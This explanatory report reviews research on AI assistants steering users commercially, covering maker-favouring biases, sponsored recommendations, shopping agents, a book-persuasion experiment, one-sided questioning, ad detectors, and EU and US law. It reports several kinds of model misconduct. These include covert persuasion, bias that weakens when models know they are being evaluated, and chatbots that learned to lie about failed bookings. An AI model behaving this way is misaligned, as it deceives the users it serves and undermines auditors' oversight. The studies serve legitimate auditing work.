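| Estimate the chance that the AI bubble bursts within five years | The AI company in which the user is thinking of investing | Claude models gave lower estimates if it was Anthropic, their maker; GPT models showed no difference; Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic if it was Google |
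| Estimate the chance that language models lead to human-level AI | The company tagged in a critical tweet that the user quotes | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 leaned toward Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Pro against Google; GPT models showed no difference |
| List research relevant to leaving an interesting job for a better-paid one | The user's employer and the company making the offer | Claude Fable 5 cited a paper that tends to support leaving in 50% of answers if Anthropic made the offer, and in 15% if Anthropic was the employer |
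| Pick the best of four answers to each question | The model named as the source of each answer | On maths proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and answers labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time |

Claude Fable 5 also summarized the same paper differently depending on whether Anthropic was making the job offer or already employed the user. A judge scored each summary from 0, for a clear argument to stay, to 100, for a clear argument to leave. The average was 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when the user already worked there. The paper says that employees can reshape a dull job, so a single answer could defensibly lean either way, and the pattern is visible only across many answers.

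The grading task is the best controlled of the four because a single model wrote all the answers and the researchers shuffled the labels, so a fair grader would pick each label 25% of the time. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, favoured answers labelled GPT-4o over those labelled Claude Opus 3 on everyday questions, but treated the two labels equally on maths proofs. Both agents also preferred labels from more capable models, which suggests they were partly using the label as a shortcut. Betley and colleagues checked whether the agents simply thought their own company's model was better, but the agents' stated ratings of the models didn't match their choices.

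An innocent explanation is more plausible for the bubble question than for the tweet. A model might take the bubble question to be about the company the user has in mind, but for the tweet, the user asked about success by any company.

To estimate how many answers a bias affected, Betley and colleagues assume that each answer is either unbiased, and follows the baseline rates, or biased, and always gives the favoured result. The share of biased answers is then

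(share favoured in the test − share favoured in the baseline) / (1 − share favoured in the baseline)

If the booking assistant recommends the expensive flight 70% of the time when its airline pays a commission and 25% of the time when nobody pays, the share of answers driven by commission would be (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 60%. Those 60 answers in every 100 include 15 that would have recommended the expensive flight anyway.

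The largest biases in the study didn't involve companies. In one task, the user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and promised to donate to a good cause if the answer fell on a particular side of a threshold. About 80% of answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were biased toward the donation, compared with 16% from GPT-5.6. Telling models that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias on average, so an audit may underestimate the bias in ordinary use if models detect that they are being tested.

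Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed the tasks mainly on Claude models. Favouring the model's maker counts as steering only if the maker is also the deployer or a sponsor. A bias toward Anthropic earns nothing for a travel site that builds its assistant on Claude, but it benefits the deployer when Anthropic runs the chatbot itself, even if nobody at the company intended it.

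Reading the instructions wouldn't reveal this bias, but withholding the relevant information can prevent it. The preference disappeared when the researchers told the grading agents to load only the questions and answers, not the labels. Asking them to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. A deployer could similarly withhold commission data from its assistant, but this would protect users only if no other part of the system used the data, for example to decide which flights to show the assistant or which questions it should ask.

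### Agents that work for the user

In the flight experiments, the assistant worked for the booking site. An agent working for the traveller might treat the same sponsor differently. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), in which Wadi and Ma varied whom an AI shopping agent worked for. According to the paper's subtitle, assigning a role induces sponsorship bias. Maier and colleagues' experiment also suggests that roles matter, because asking models to act as independent advisers cut sponsored recommendations by more than half. But the request had almost no effect on some models, including Gemma 4 E4B, which may have treated the new role as fictional.

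*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as agents that book and buy for a user. The agents were given the user's rule, to take the cheapest option that met the requirements. Each situation included a decoy that met the requirements but cost 10 to 25% more. When the platform moved the decoy to the top and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you", agents booked it 12% of the time, up from 11%.

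*CAVEAT* (Li and Epperson, 2026) simulated nine online marketplaces with eight common ways of steering shoppers. Agents from five model families bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of trials without steering and 17.3% of trials with it.

Liu suggests several reasons for the difference. The agents in *SovereignPA-Bench* had an explicit rule and saw every price in a list of only six options. The cues they faced were false, while the cues in *CAVEAT* were true. The two studies also used different models. Since these differences occur together, the results don't show which one protected the agents. Giving the agents in *CAVEAT* the same explicit rule would be a useful next experiment.

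Both studies compare a platform that steers with one that doesn't, but keep the promoted product the same. This is enough to measure how far an agent departs from the user's interests. Attributing the change to sponsorship itself would require sponsoring each product in turn, because a prominent label may work better on a product that already has the highest rating.

Few tests of this kind cover the newest models. *Selective Elicitation* used GPT-6 Sol and found that mentioning the platform's interest in a product, while asking the model to remain helpful, changed none of 40 recommendations. But only the part of the system that questioned the user received this instruction. The part that made the recommendation wasn't given the sponsor's identity, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol would have passed the flight test.

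### Marketplaces where auditors cannot swap the sponsor

All these experiments used simulated shops or prompts that the researchers wrote. On a live marketplace, an outside auditor can't change who benefits. For example, Amazon's own-brand batteries belong to Amazon in every search, and nobody outside the company can assign them to a rival for half of the shoppers.

The usual substitute is to compare products that look alike. An auditor can record each product's price, rating, number of reviews and delivery time, then check whether Amazon's products rank above others with the same figures. But Amazon has information the auditor lacks, such as how often buyers return each item. If buyers return Amazon's batteries less often than other brands, a ranking designed purely to please customers would also put them first, and the auditor would wrongly attribute their position to favouritism.

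Another difficulty is that comparing only products with similar numbers of reviews can make favouritism look smaller than it is. Products at the top of the results sell more and so collect more reviews. If Amazon's batteries have many reviews because Amazon promoted them last year, comparing them only with other heavily reviewed batteries treats the result of past favouritism as a sign of merit.

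*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) avoids differences in product quality by comparing sellers of the same item. Amazon's Buy Box algorithm picks one of them as the default seller. The researchers asked language models to choose a seller from the same offers and compared their choices with Amazon's. They suggest that agents designed to serve users could counter algorithms that serve the platform. But the models gave different weights to price, ratings and delivery time, so they don't provide a single neutral standard. A disagreement with the Buy Box could mean that Amazon favours some sellers, or only that it gives fast delivery more weight than the model does.

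An auditor can also use a change in who pays. Suppose an airline begins paying the booking site on 1 June, and the share of searches in which the assistant recommends it rises from 20% in May to 45% in June. On similar routes where no payments changed, the share for comparable flights rises from 20% to 25%. The estimated effect of the payment is (45 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if nothing else changed for that airline alone, but an airline that starts paying for recommendations may also cut its fares that month. The auditor also has to learn the date of the contract, which both companies may keep secret.

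The deployer has none of these problems because it knows every contract and can run the assistant on copies of past requests with the payments swapped, without showing customers the results.

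## What users and transcripts fail to reveal

An auditor who can't swap the sponsor might ask users about steering or read their conversations with the assistant. But users miss most steering, and even a complete transcript may not show whether a recommendation suited the user.

### Two thousand readers choose a book

Most of the evidence on what users notice comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a pair of experiments that Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran in January and February 2026. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, and told them they would receive it. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest on average, and people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

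Participants used one of five systems:

- a search engine that listed sponsored books first;
- a neutral chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book in the same way;
- a persuading chatbot, with instructions to talk people into sponsored books;
- a labelled chatbot, which also persuaded, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book;
- a hiding chatbot, with instructions to persuade without letting the participant notice.

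| System | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Hiding chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, but replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between those two could be chance. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among the five models behind the chatbots, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

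To measure detection accuracy, the study first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias, then asked those who had to name the books they thought the system was promoting. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% reported bias and were right about 80.1% of the books they named, which gives an average score of 17.9%. The average is low because most participants noticed no bias, even though those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

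Some people also report bias out of general suspicion. In the search group, 11.7% reported bias, but only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, close to the rate expected from guessing. If researchers had asked only whether people noticed bias, they would have found a gap of about 11 points between the search engine and the persuading chatbot, while the gap in sponsored choices was 39 points. They would also have missed the effect of the hiding chatbot. It raised sponsored choices by 18 points, but participants did not report bias in it significantly more often than in the search engine.

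Hiding made the chatbot less effective for the deployer, cutting the excess over the 20% baseline by about half, from 41 points to 21. The hiding chatbot appealed less often to the reader's own tastes and described the other books more fully. A deployer worried about complaints might still accept the smaller effect.

Salvi and colleagues compared the chatbots' tactics in conversations that ended with the user choosing a sponsored book and those that didn't. The best predictor of a sponsored choice was attaching caveats to the unsponsored books, followed by describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. Superlatives showed no significant association, possibly because the chatbots used them for almost every sponsored book, which left little to compare. Users may notice gushing praise, but they can't easily tell that a chatbot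 has been lukewarm about a book they have never heard of.

An earlier and smaller experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), also found that people overlook promotion. Its 179 participants used a chatbot that, in some groups, worked targeted advertisements into its answers. Even with an advertising disclosure on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. Without the disclosure, participants rated answers containing advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. Many noticed that the chatbot mentioned a product but didn't think of it as advertising, so survey results will depend on whether the questions use the word "product" or "advertising".

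### What the label changed

The labelled chatbot sold sponsored books to 55.5% of participants, against 61.2% for the unlabelled one. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the warning and labels may still have removed up to about a third of the persuasion, but almost certainly not most of it. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a second study, so random assignment didn't guarantee that the two groups were alike.

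Only 40% of people in the labelled group reported any bias, although all of them had been warned that the chatbot would promote some products. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. Some participants may also have thought that disclosed promotion isn't bias. The chatbots didn't soften their pitch when labels were present, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

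The result means that a visible label gives an auditor little evidence that users have discounted the advice beside it.

### Keep the book or take a dollar

Steering someone toward a book they like just as much does them little harm. To measure how much participants valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues let them keep the book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Users of the persuading chatbot kept the book 7.4 percentage points more often than users of the neutral chatbot, with an interval from 1.8 points less to 16.5 points more. If the persuading chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money.

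This is good evidence that the chatbot didn't leave people with books they immediately regretted. It is weaker evidence that they lost nothing, because the test detects a loss only when a reader is steered from a book they value at more than a dollar to one they value at less. A reader steered from a book worth $6 to them to one worth $2 would keep either book rather than take the dollar. The test would also miss a drop from 80 cents to 10 cents, because the reader would take the dollar in both cases. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40.

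People also decided whether to keep the book before reading it. If the chatbot's praise had raised their expectations, they would have been just as willing to keep a worse book. Bilgic and Mooney's test for promotion would have detected this, because it compares ratings before and after someone tries an item.

The design also meant that persuasion could do little harm. Each chatbot search returned the five books closest to the request, and one of them was randomly chosen as the sponsored book, so a persuaded reader usually got a book that fitted the request about as well as the others. Readers also didn't have to pay for the book they chose. In the booking example, the sponsored flight costs the user $700 more, so a finding that persuaded people are content with an equally suitable free book doesn't apply there.

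Finally, the researchers told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points in the persuading group, 3.2 with the neutral chatbot and 1.2 with the search engine, where the drop could be due to chance. In the persuading group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while 5 people switched from the dollar to the book.

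Those 26 may have learned that their book was worse than the chatbot had led them to believe. But news of the sponsorship can't be the whole explanation, because the labelled group dropped by 5.0 points even though its members had seen the labels throughout. Some people may have given up the book in protest, since the debriefing also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. Their reaction is better evidence that they objected to the method than that the book was wrong for them. On accounts such as Klenk's, which don't require manipulation to cause harm, that objection can be justified even if the book was good.

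### One transcript, two users

Reading the conversations avoids the problem of inattentive users. *Selective Elicitation*, the study of which questions a shopping agent asks, gives an example of manipulation that even a perfect reader would miss.

Suppose a user is choosing between two pairs of headphones, each scored on comfort, battery life and sound.

| | Sound | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
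|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Pair B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

The maker of pair B is the sponsor. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The two pairs have the same battery life, so an honest assistant would ask about sound and comfort to find out which pair suits the user. Its question mentions comfort, the sponsor's strength, but leaves out sound, the rival's strength.

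Now take two users. One gives sound 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. The other gives sound 22%, comfort 68% and battery life 10%. Both truthfully answer "wearing comfort", and the system recommends pair B to both. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* scores each pair by its weighted average out of 1, less 1/400 for each unit of price above the cheaper pair. For the user who cares most about sound, pair A scores

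0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760

The other scores follow in the same way:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| User who cares most about sound | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| User who cares most about comfort | 0.530 | 0.801 |

The recommendation is right for one user and wrong for the other, but their transcripts are identical. No reader, however intelligent, could tell from the transcripts which user had lost out.

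The part of the system that makes the recommendation isn't faulty either. Suppose it starts by treating every combination of weights as equally likely. The three qualities then have equal expected weights, and the pairs are almost level, at 0.633 for A and 0.639 for B. Learning that comfort matters more than battery life changes the expected weights to 1/3 for sound, 1/2 for comfort and 1/6 for battery life. Pair A now scores 0.600 and pair B 0.706, so B is the sensible choice on the evidence, even though the assistant steered the result by choosing that question.

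The study then ran three versions of the questioner on 40 simulated cases, using GPT-6 Sol to write the questions and swapping the sponsor between the two products. The recommender was never given the sponsor's identity.

| Instruction to the questioner | Sponsored product chosen | Average change in the user's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a useful question about the trade-off | 40% | – |
| The platform benefits from one product, but remain helpful | 40% | 0 |
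| Ask about the sponsor's strength and omit the rival's | 70% | −0.055 |

Under the mild instruction, the model still asked about both qualities that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases. The targeted instruction left 12 simulated users worse off and none better off. All 12 were among the 24 cases where the sponsored product wasn't the best choice. Users still got the sponsored product when it was the best choice. A different model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, made the same choices from the same answers in every case.

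The experiment shows that biased questions can steer people even when the final step is unbiased. It gives no reason to think that shopping assistants start asking such questions on their own, because the only harmful version was explicitly instructed to ask them. The users were formulas with invented weights, whereas real shoppers might volunteer that they care about sound. Every case also followed the same template of two products with opposite strengths.

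A language model then judged 20 of the targeted conversations. It found the final recommendation consistent with the visible evidence in all 20, including five in which the user had lost more than 0.05. But it also marked all 20 as failing to cover the main trade-off. So a full transcript can show that a question was one-sided, even if it can't show which users it harmed.

An auditor can measure how much a question leaves unknown by calculating the largest loss that a recommendation could cause any user who gave the same answer. After the biased headphone question, a user who cares mostly about sound, a little about comfort and not at all about battery life could have given the same answer, so recommending pair B could cause a loss as large as 0.53. If the assistant had asked about sound and comfort, following the answer could have caused a loss of at most 0.03. With 0.05 as the largest acceptable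 loss, this check passed 34 of the 40 recommendations that followed neutral questions and 16 of those that followed targeted ones. The check is strict, since it passed only 4 of the 16 targeted cases in which the sponsored product really was best, and it needs a scoring formula that nobody has for real users. Asking the neutral question in the first place is a simpler remedy.

### When choices reveal what someone wants

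A deployer's records contain many choices, often by the same person under different arrangements of the page. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, worked out when enough of these choices would reveal what the person really wants, and so whether a given arrangement helps.

In one model of framing, a frame is a feature of the presentation, such as the order of a list, that can affect what people choose but not how good each option is for them. A person with true preferences P who sees frame f chooses as if their preferences were d(P, f). The observer knows d, the rule for how frames distort choices, but not P. One frame is at least as good as another if, for every P that could have produced the recorded behaviour, it leads to choices that are at least as good according to P.

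Suppose someone choosing between four hotels likes Cedar best, then Ash, Birch and Dune, but considers both Cedar and Ash good enough and books whichever of the two is listed first. Nobody could tell from their bookings which of the two they prefer, however many orders the site tried. A site that puts Ash first because Ash pays a commission could say that its users like Ash best, and nobody could confirm or refute this from the booking records.

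Suppose instead that the person looks at a first page of two hotels, picks the better one available, and turns to the second page only if both are full. The site first puts Ash and Birch on the first page and Cedar and Dune on the second. Over many visits, with different hotels full, the person's choices show that they prefer Ash to Birch and Cedar to Dune. The site then puts Ash and Dune on the first page, and the choices show that the person prefers Ash to Dune and Cedar to Birch. Ash and Cedar both beat Birch and Dune, so two arrangements are enough to show that they belong on the first page, even though the site has no evidence of whether the person prefers Ash or Cedar.

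Benkert and Netzer prove that enough observations will identify a best frame if and only if the person's true preferences are identifiable. Preferences are identifiable when any other preferences would lead to a different choice under at least one frame, which is true for the second hotel-seeker but not the first.

If each new frame erases the effect of the previous one, so that d(d(P, f₁), f₂) = d(P, f₂), then no amount of data can rule out any frame as inferior. This happens with people who always accept a default when there are two options. Even when preferences can be identified in principle, it can be impractical to do so. With n options, the observer might need up to n! − 1 frames, which is 23 for four hotels and more than 3.6 million for ten.

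The result generously assumes that the observer already knows how frames distort choices. With Ash and Birch shown first, both kinds of hotel-seeker would book Ash even when Cedar had rooms, and a site that mistook one kind for the other would draw the wrong conclusion. But the result concerns what an observer can learn from choices alone. An auditor of the booking assistant doesn't need to infer anybody's preferences to know that, of two equivalent flights, the one that costs $700 less is better for the user.

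Records of how long people take to decide can also help, because people choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) uses these times to compare two groups who face opposite defaults. Its method finds the moment when the share of the first group that has chosen its default and the share of the second group that has chosen its own add up to 100%. The first group's share at that moment estimates the proportion of people who truly prefer its default. The method assumes that the two defaults influence an undecided person equally strongly in opposite directions, and that strength of preference affects speed in the same way under both.

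They tested this on data from about 600 people asked whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. When the default was no appointment, 34.2% declined, compared with 30.3% when the default was an appointment and 33.5% when there was no default. The estimate from response times was 33.8%, closer to the no-default figure than the 32.3% from averaging the two defaults. When the researchers redrew the sample 5,000 times, their method came closest of three in 57% of the draws. In draws where the comparison made sense, it picked the better default 66% of the time. This accuracy is useful, but not enough to settle a dispute with a company about its page design.

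### Detectors of advertising text

An auditor checking millions of answers will want software to read them. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested seven programs that look for advertisements in answers from AI search engines. They trained the programs on a public collection of answers into which language models had inserted advertisements. Then they varied the advertisements' style, as an advertiser trying to avoid detection might, making them overt or covert and appealing to emotions or to reasons such as price. They also had newer models write some of the advertisements.

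The table shows the share of advertisements that four of the programs found, first for advertisements in the original style and then for covert ones that appealed to reasons and were written by newer models, the hardest combination for most of these programs.

| How the program works | Original style | Covert style, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word or part of a word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
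| ModernBERT, checking whether neighbouring sentences belong together | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, a smaller model, checking neighbouring sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, looking for telltale words | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The program that labels every word probably does best because it can use the whole answer, for example by linking a warm adjective to a product's name. The random forest is light enough to run on a phone, but it missed more than half of the covert advertisements. Emotional appeals were usually easier to find than rational ones, perhaps because an emotional story needs extra words.

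The best program also wrongly flagged only about 10 of the 4,316 answers without advertisements. Even so, if only one answer in a hundred contained an advertisement, nearly one in five of the answers it flagged would not contain one. It was much less reliable at marking exactly where an advertisement began and ended, which is necessary for removing it.

These results may not last, because in every test a model had inserted the advertisement into an existing answer. The detectors may have learned to recognize signs of the insertion. Companies could avoid leaving such signs by letting advertisers influence the wording as the model writes. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which aims to earn more from advertisers while keeping answers natural, and tests it on requests about workouts, holidays and cars. Heineking and colleagues leave detecting such advertising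 to future work.

More fundamentally, the detectors look for promotional text, and an assistant can steer users without any. The booking assistant can list the expensive flight first, leave out the cheap one or ask about reputation. An ad detector also isn't designed to flag a caveat about a rival product. The text can't show who paid, either. "It has an easy connection" could be honest advice or a sales pitch, depending on why the assistant included it.

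### What each level of access lets an auditor establish

Salvi and colleagues observe that auditing these systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Each kind of access lets auditors answer different questions. Each row in the table adds to the ones above it.

| The auditor can see | The auditor can establish | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: the assistant's replies to test requests | Whether replies contain promotional text, leave out prices or differ between rich and poor users | Whether payments caused any of this |
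| Logs: full conversations, the options shown and what users chose | Whether the assistant asks one-sided questions or hides options; with payment records, whether sponsored products sell better than similar ones | Why the assistant behaves this way |
| Instructions: the private text given to each part of the system | Whether the deployer asked for steering and, if the auditor can rerun the system with the sponsor swapped, how much difference it makes | Whether training built in other biases |
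| Training objective: what earned the system a reward | Whether training gave the system an incentive to influence users | Whether the system acts on that incentive |

Logs become much more informative if the deployer picks sponsors at random. In the book study, anyone who knew which books were sponsored could measure the steering by comparing 61.2% with the 20% expected by chance, without reading any conversations. A regulator could ask a deployer to randomise sponsorship in a small share of real conversations. Without randomisation, an auditor has to compare products that look alike but may differ in ways the logs don't record.

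Instructions are the most direct evidence of what a deployer wanted, but they don't reliably show how the system behaves. The mild instruction in the headphone study looks suspicious but had no effect. Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer, and that reassuring instruction didn't restrain it. An auditor therefore has to run the system as well as read the prompts for every part of it. In the headphone study, only the questioner knew about the sponsor, so someone who inspected the recommender alone would have found nothing.

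That example also complicates one of the remedies Salvi and colleagues suggest, separating the recommending function from commercial aims. The headphone recommender was already separate. Separation protects users only if commercial aims are also kept out of decisions about which questions to ask and which products to put forward.

Knowing a system's training objective helps an auditor most when the objective rewards something like commission, because the auditor then knows what to test for. The auditor learns less from an objective with no commercial term, because a system can learn to deceive users without one. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots only to earn users' approval, and some learned to lie about failed bookings. The auditor would still need to examine how the trained system behaves, including with small groups of users.

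None of these records contains what the user would have wanted if they had known all the facts, so they aren't enough to establish harm in cases like the headphones. The auditor also has to ask users the question the assistant left out, or ask them again after they have lived with the purchase for a while.

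## Disclosure, duties of loyalty and the law

Even complete records may not show which users an assistant harmed. How far a law restrains steering therefore depends largely on whether a complainant must prove harm or manipulation, or only point to a missing disclosure. Suppose the booking site serves customers in the European Union and the United States, and its assistant steers them to the $1,300 flight.

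### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans some manipulative systems outright. A regulator has to show that:

- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore made a decision they would not otherwise have made;
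- this caused someone significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Falsely saying that the cheap flight has sold out is clearly a deceptive technique. The leading question about reputation is harder to classify. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission excludes lawful persuasion but accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The deployer therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying that nobody wrote the question on purpose.

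A regulator can swap the sponsor to show that commissions change the assistant's recommendations, but a traveller can't tell whether their own recommendation was affected.

The requirement of significant harm is the biggest obstacle to applying the ban. Financial harm counts under the guidelines, and its significance depends partly on how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the people affected are, but there is no minimum sum. Losing $700 is far more serious for a poor customer than for a rich one, so the same lie might break the ban only when told to the poor customer.

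Franklin and colleagues criticised a 2023 draft of the article for protecting behaviour but not preferences. A recommender could change what people want today and affect what they buy only much later, when the connection would be hard to prove. The adopted text still refers to behaviour. Franklin and colleagues' own definition of an informed decision requires, among other things, that nobody manipulated the person. This makes the definition circular in a rule that identifies manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions.

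### Interfaces, paid rankings and labels

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which publish material that others supply. A booking site where airlines post their own offers is probably a platform, while a site that only resells tickets may not be. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A design can breach the article without causing significant harm. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified.

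But Article 25 excludes anything already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the core of EU consumer law since 2005. That directive covers most ways of getting a consumer to buy a ticket. A complainant generally has to show that a misleading statement or omission was likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. However, practices on the directive's blacklist are unfair whatever their effect, and since 2022 these have included search results that don't clearly disclose payment for a higher ranking. If a request to a chatbot counts as a search, an assistant would break this rule by putting the sponsor's flight first because of a higher commission without disclosing it.

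The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to label each advertisement, say who is behind it and who paid for it, and give the main reasons why the user is seeing it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a message counts as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform specifically to promote it. An airline that pays for the top position is clearly advertising. If it pays 10% on every ticket sold, wherever the flight appears, the deployer could argue that the airline is paying for sales and not for promotion. A deployer that promotes its own travel insurance receives no payment from anyone else, so the definition doesn't seem to cover that promotion.

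Solarova and colleagues studied advertising on TikTok that this definition misses. For ten days they ran three pairs of simulated accounts, each a minor and an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos. The advertisements TikTok itself sold showed no sign of targeting minors by interest, which the Act forbids. Other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid promotions, matched the minors' interests closely, and this match was five to eight times stronger than for formal advertisements shown to adults. Three pairs are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a platform can comply with the rule while its recommender targets minors with advertising the rule doesn't cover.

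Under Article 27, platforms must also set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters their recommenders use and why these matter. The booking site would have to mention commissions if they were among the main parameters. A user who read this would know that commissions affect the order, but not which flights earn the site a commission. Even users who know the recommender's whole rule can lose the benefit of its advice, as the users in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model do.

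### Deception in American law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The commission's 1983 policy statement on deception treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choice. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money.

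The assistant's remark about the single stop can meet these conditions even though it is true, because the commission considers the overall impression. An undisclosed sales commission can also mislead a traveller who reasonably takes the advice to be impartial. Travellers can't sue under this Act themselves, so they must rely on the commission or on state consumer laws.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply if the assistant never mentions the commission. None of these conclusions comes from a decided case.

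| What the assistant does | AI Act ban | EU consumer law | US law on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the $1,300 flight without giving a reason | Unlikely to apply | Probably a breach, as hidden advertising | A breach if users reasonably expect impartial advice |
| Lists that flight first, with both prices visible | Unlikely to apply | A breach if the airline paid for the position and the list counts as search results | Harder to prove, since users can compare the prices |
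| Asks the leading question | Could apply if the harm is significant | Possibly a breach | Hard to prove, because a question makes no direct claim |
| Says truthfully that it makes one stop, but not that the cheap one does too | Could apply if the harm is significant | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| Falsely says that the cheap flight has sold out | Applies if the harm is significant | A breach | A breach |

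A deployer could avoid several of these breaches by clearly disclosing the commission while continuing to favour the expensive flight. People might still follow the advice, since labels had little measurable effect in the book experiment.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the proposal, and the Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

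Article 10 would forbid any trader with an online interface to design or run it in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". This wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but that article applies only to platforms and excludes practices that consumer law covers. Article 10 drops both limits, either of which could exempt the booking site. Because the wording requires only that deception or manipulation be "likely", a regulator wouldn't have to find a customer whom the assistant had misled. The Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

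Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". That could help a regulator act against a chatbot that holds people's attention without selling them anything. But addictive features would be on by default, and users would have to switch them off themselves. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a "historic mistake" (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, The Brussels Times).

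Consumers would also get clear rights when an AI agent buys something for them, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Sibony and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the proposal protects people well enough when they use such agents. One difficulty is that rules about interfaces are designed for people who see the interface, and someone who buys through an agent may not see it.

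### Advertisements in ChatGPT

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Their full study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, written with Ro Encarnación and published in August, used 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts sent 335 different prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. That is fewer than three per 100 conversations.

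The advertisements were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised, and generally promoted a company rather than a particular product. This is good evidence about labelling and layout, but it doesn't show whether advertising affected the answers, because a company can keep its advertisements in a separate box and still train its model to favour advertisers. Comparing accounts with and without advertisements wouldn't settle this either if both used the same model.

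Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so an account with an income $50,000 higher had less than half the odds. The study found no significant relationship with race, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The study didn't establish why income mattered. Advertisers might have chosen poorer audiences, or the simulated conversations might have differed in ways that attracted more advertisements.

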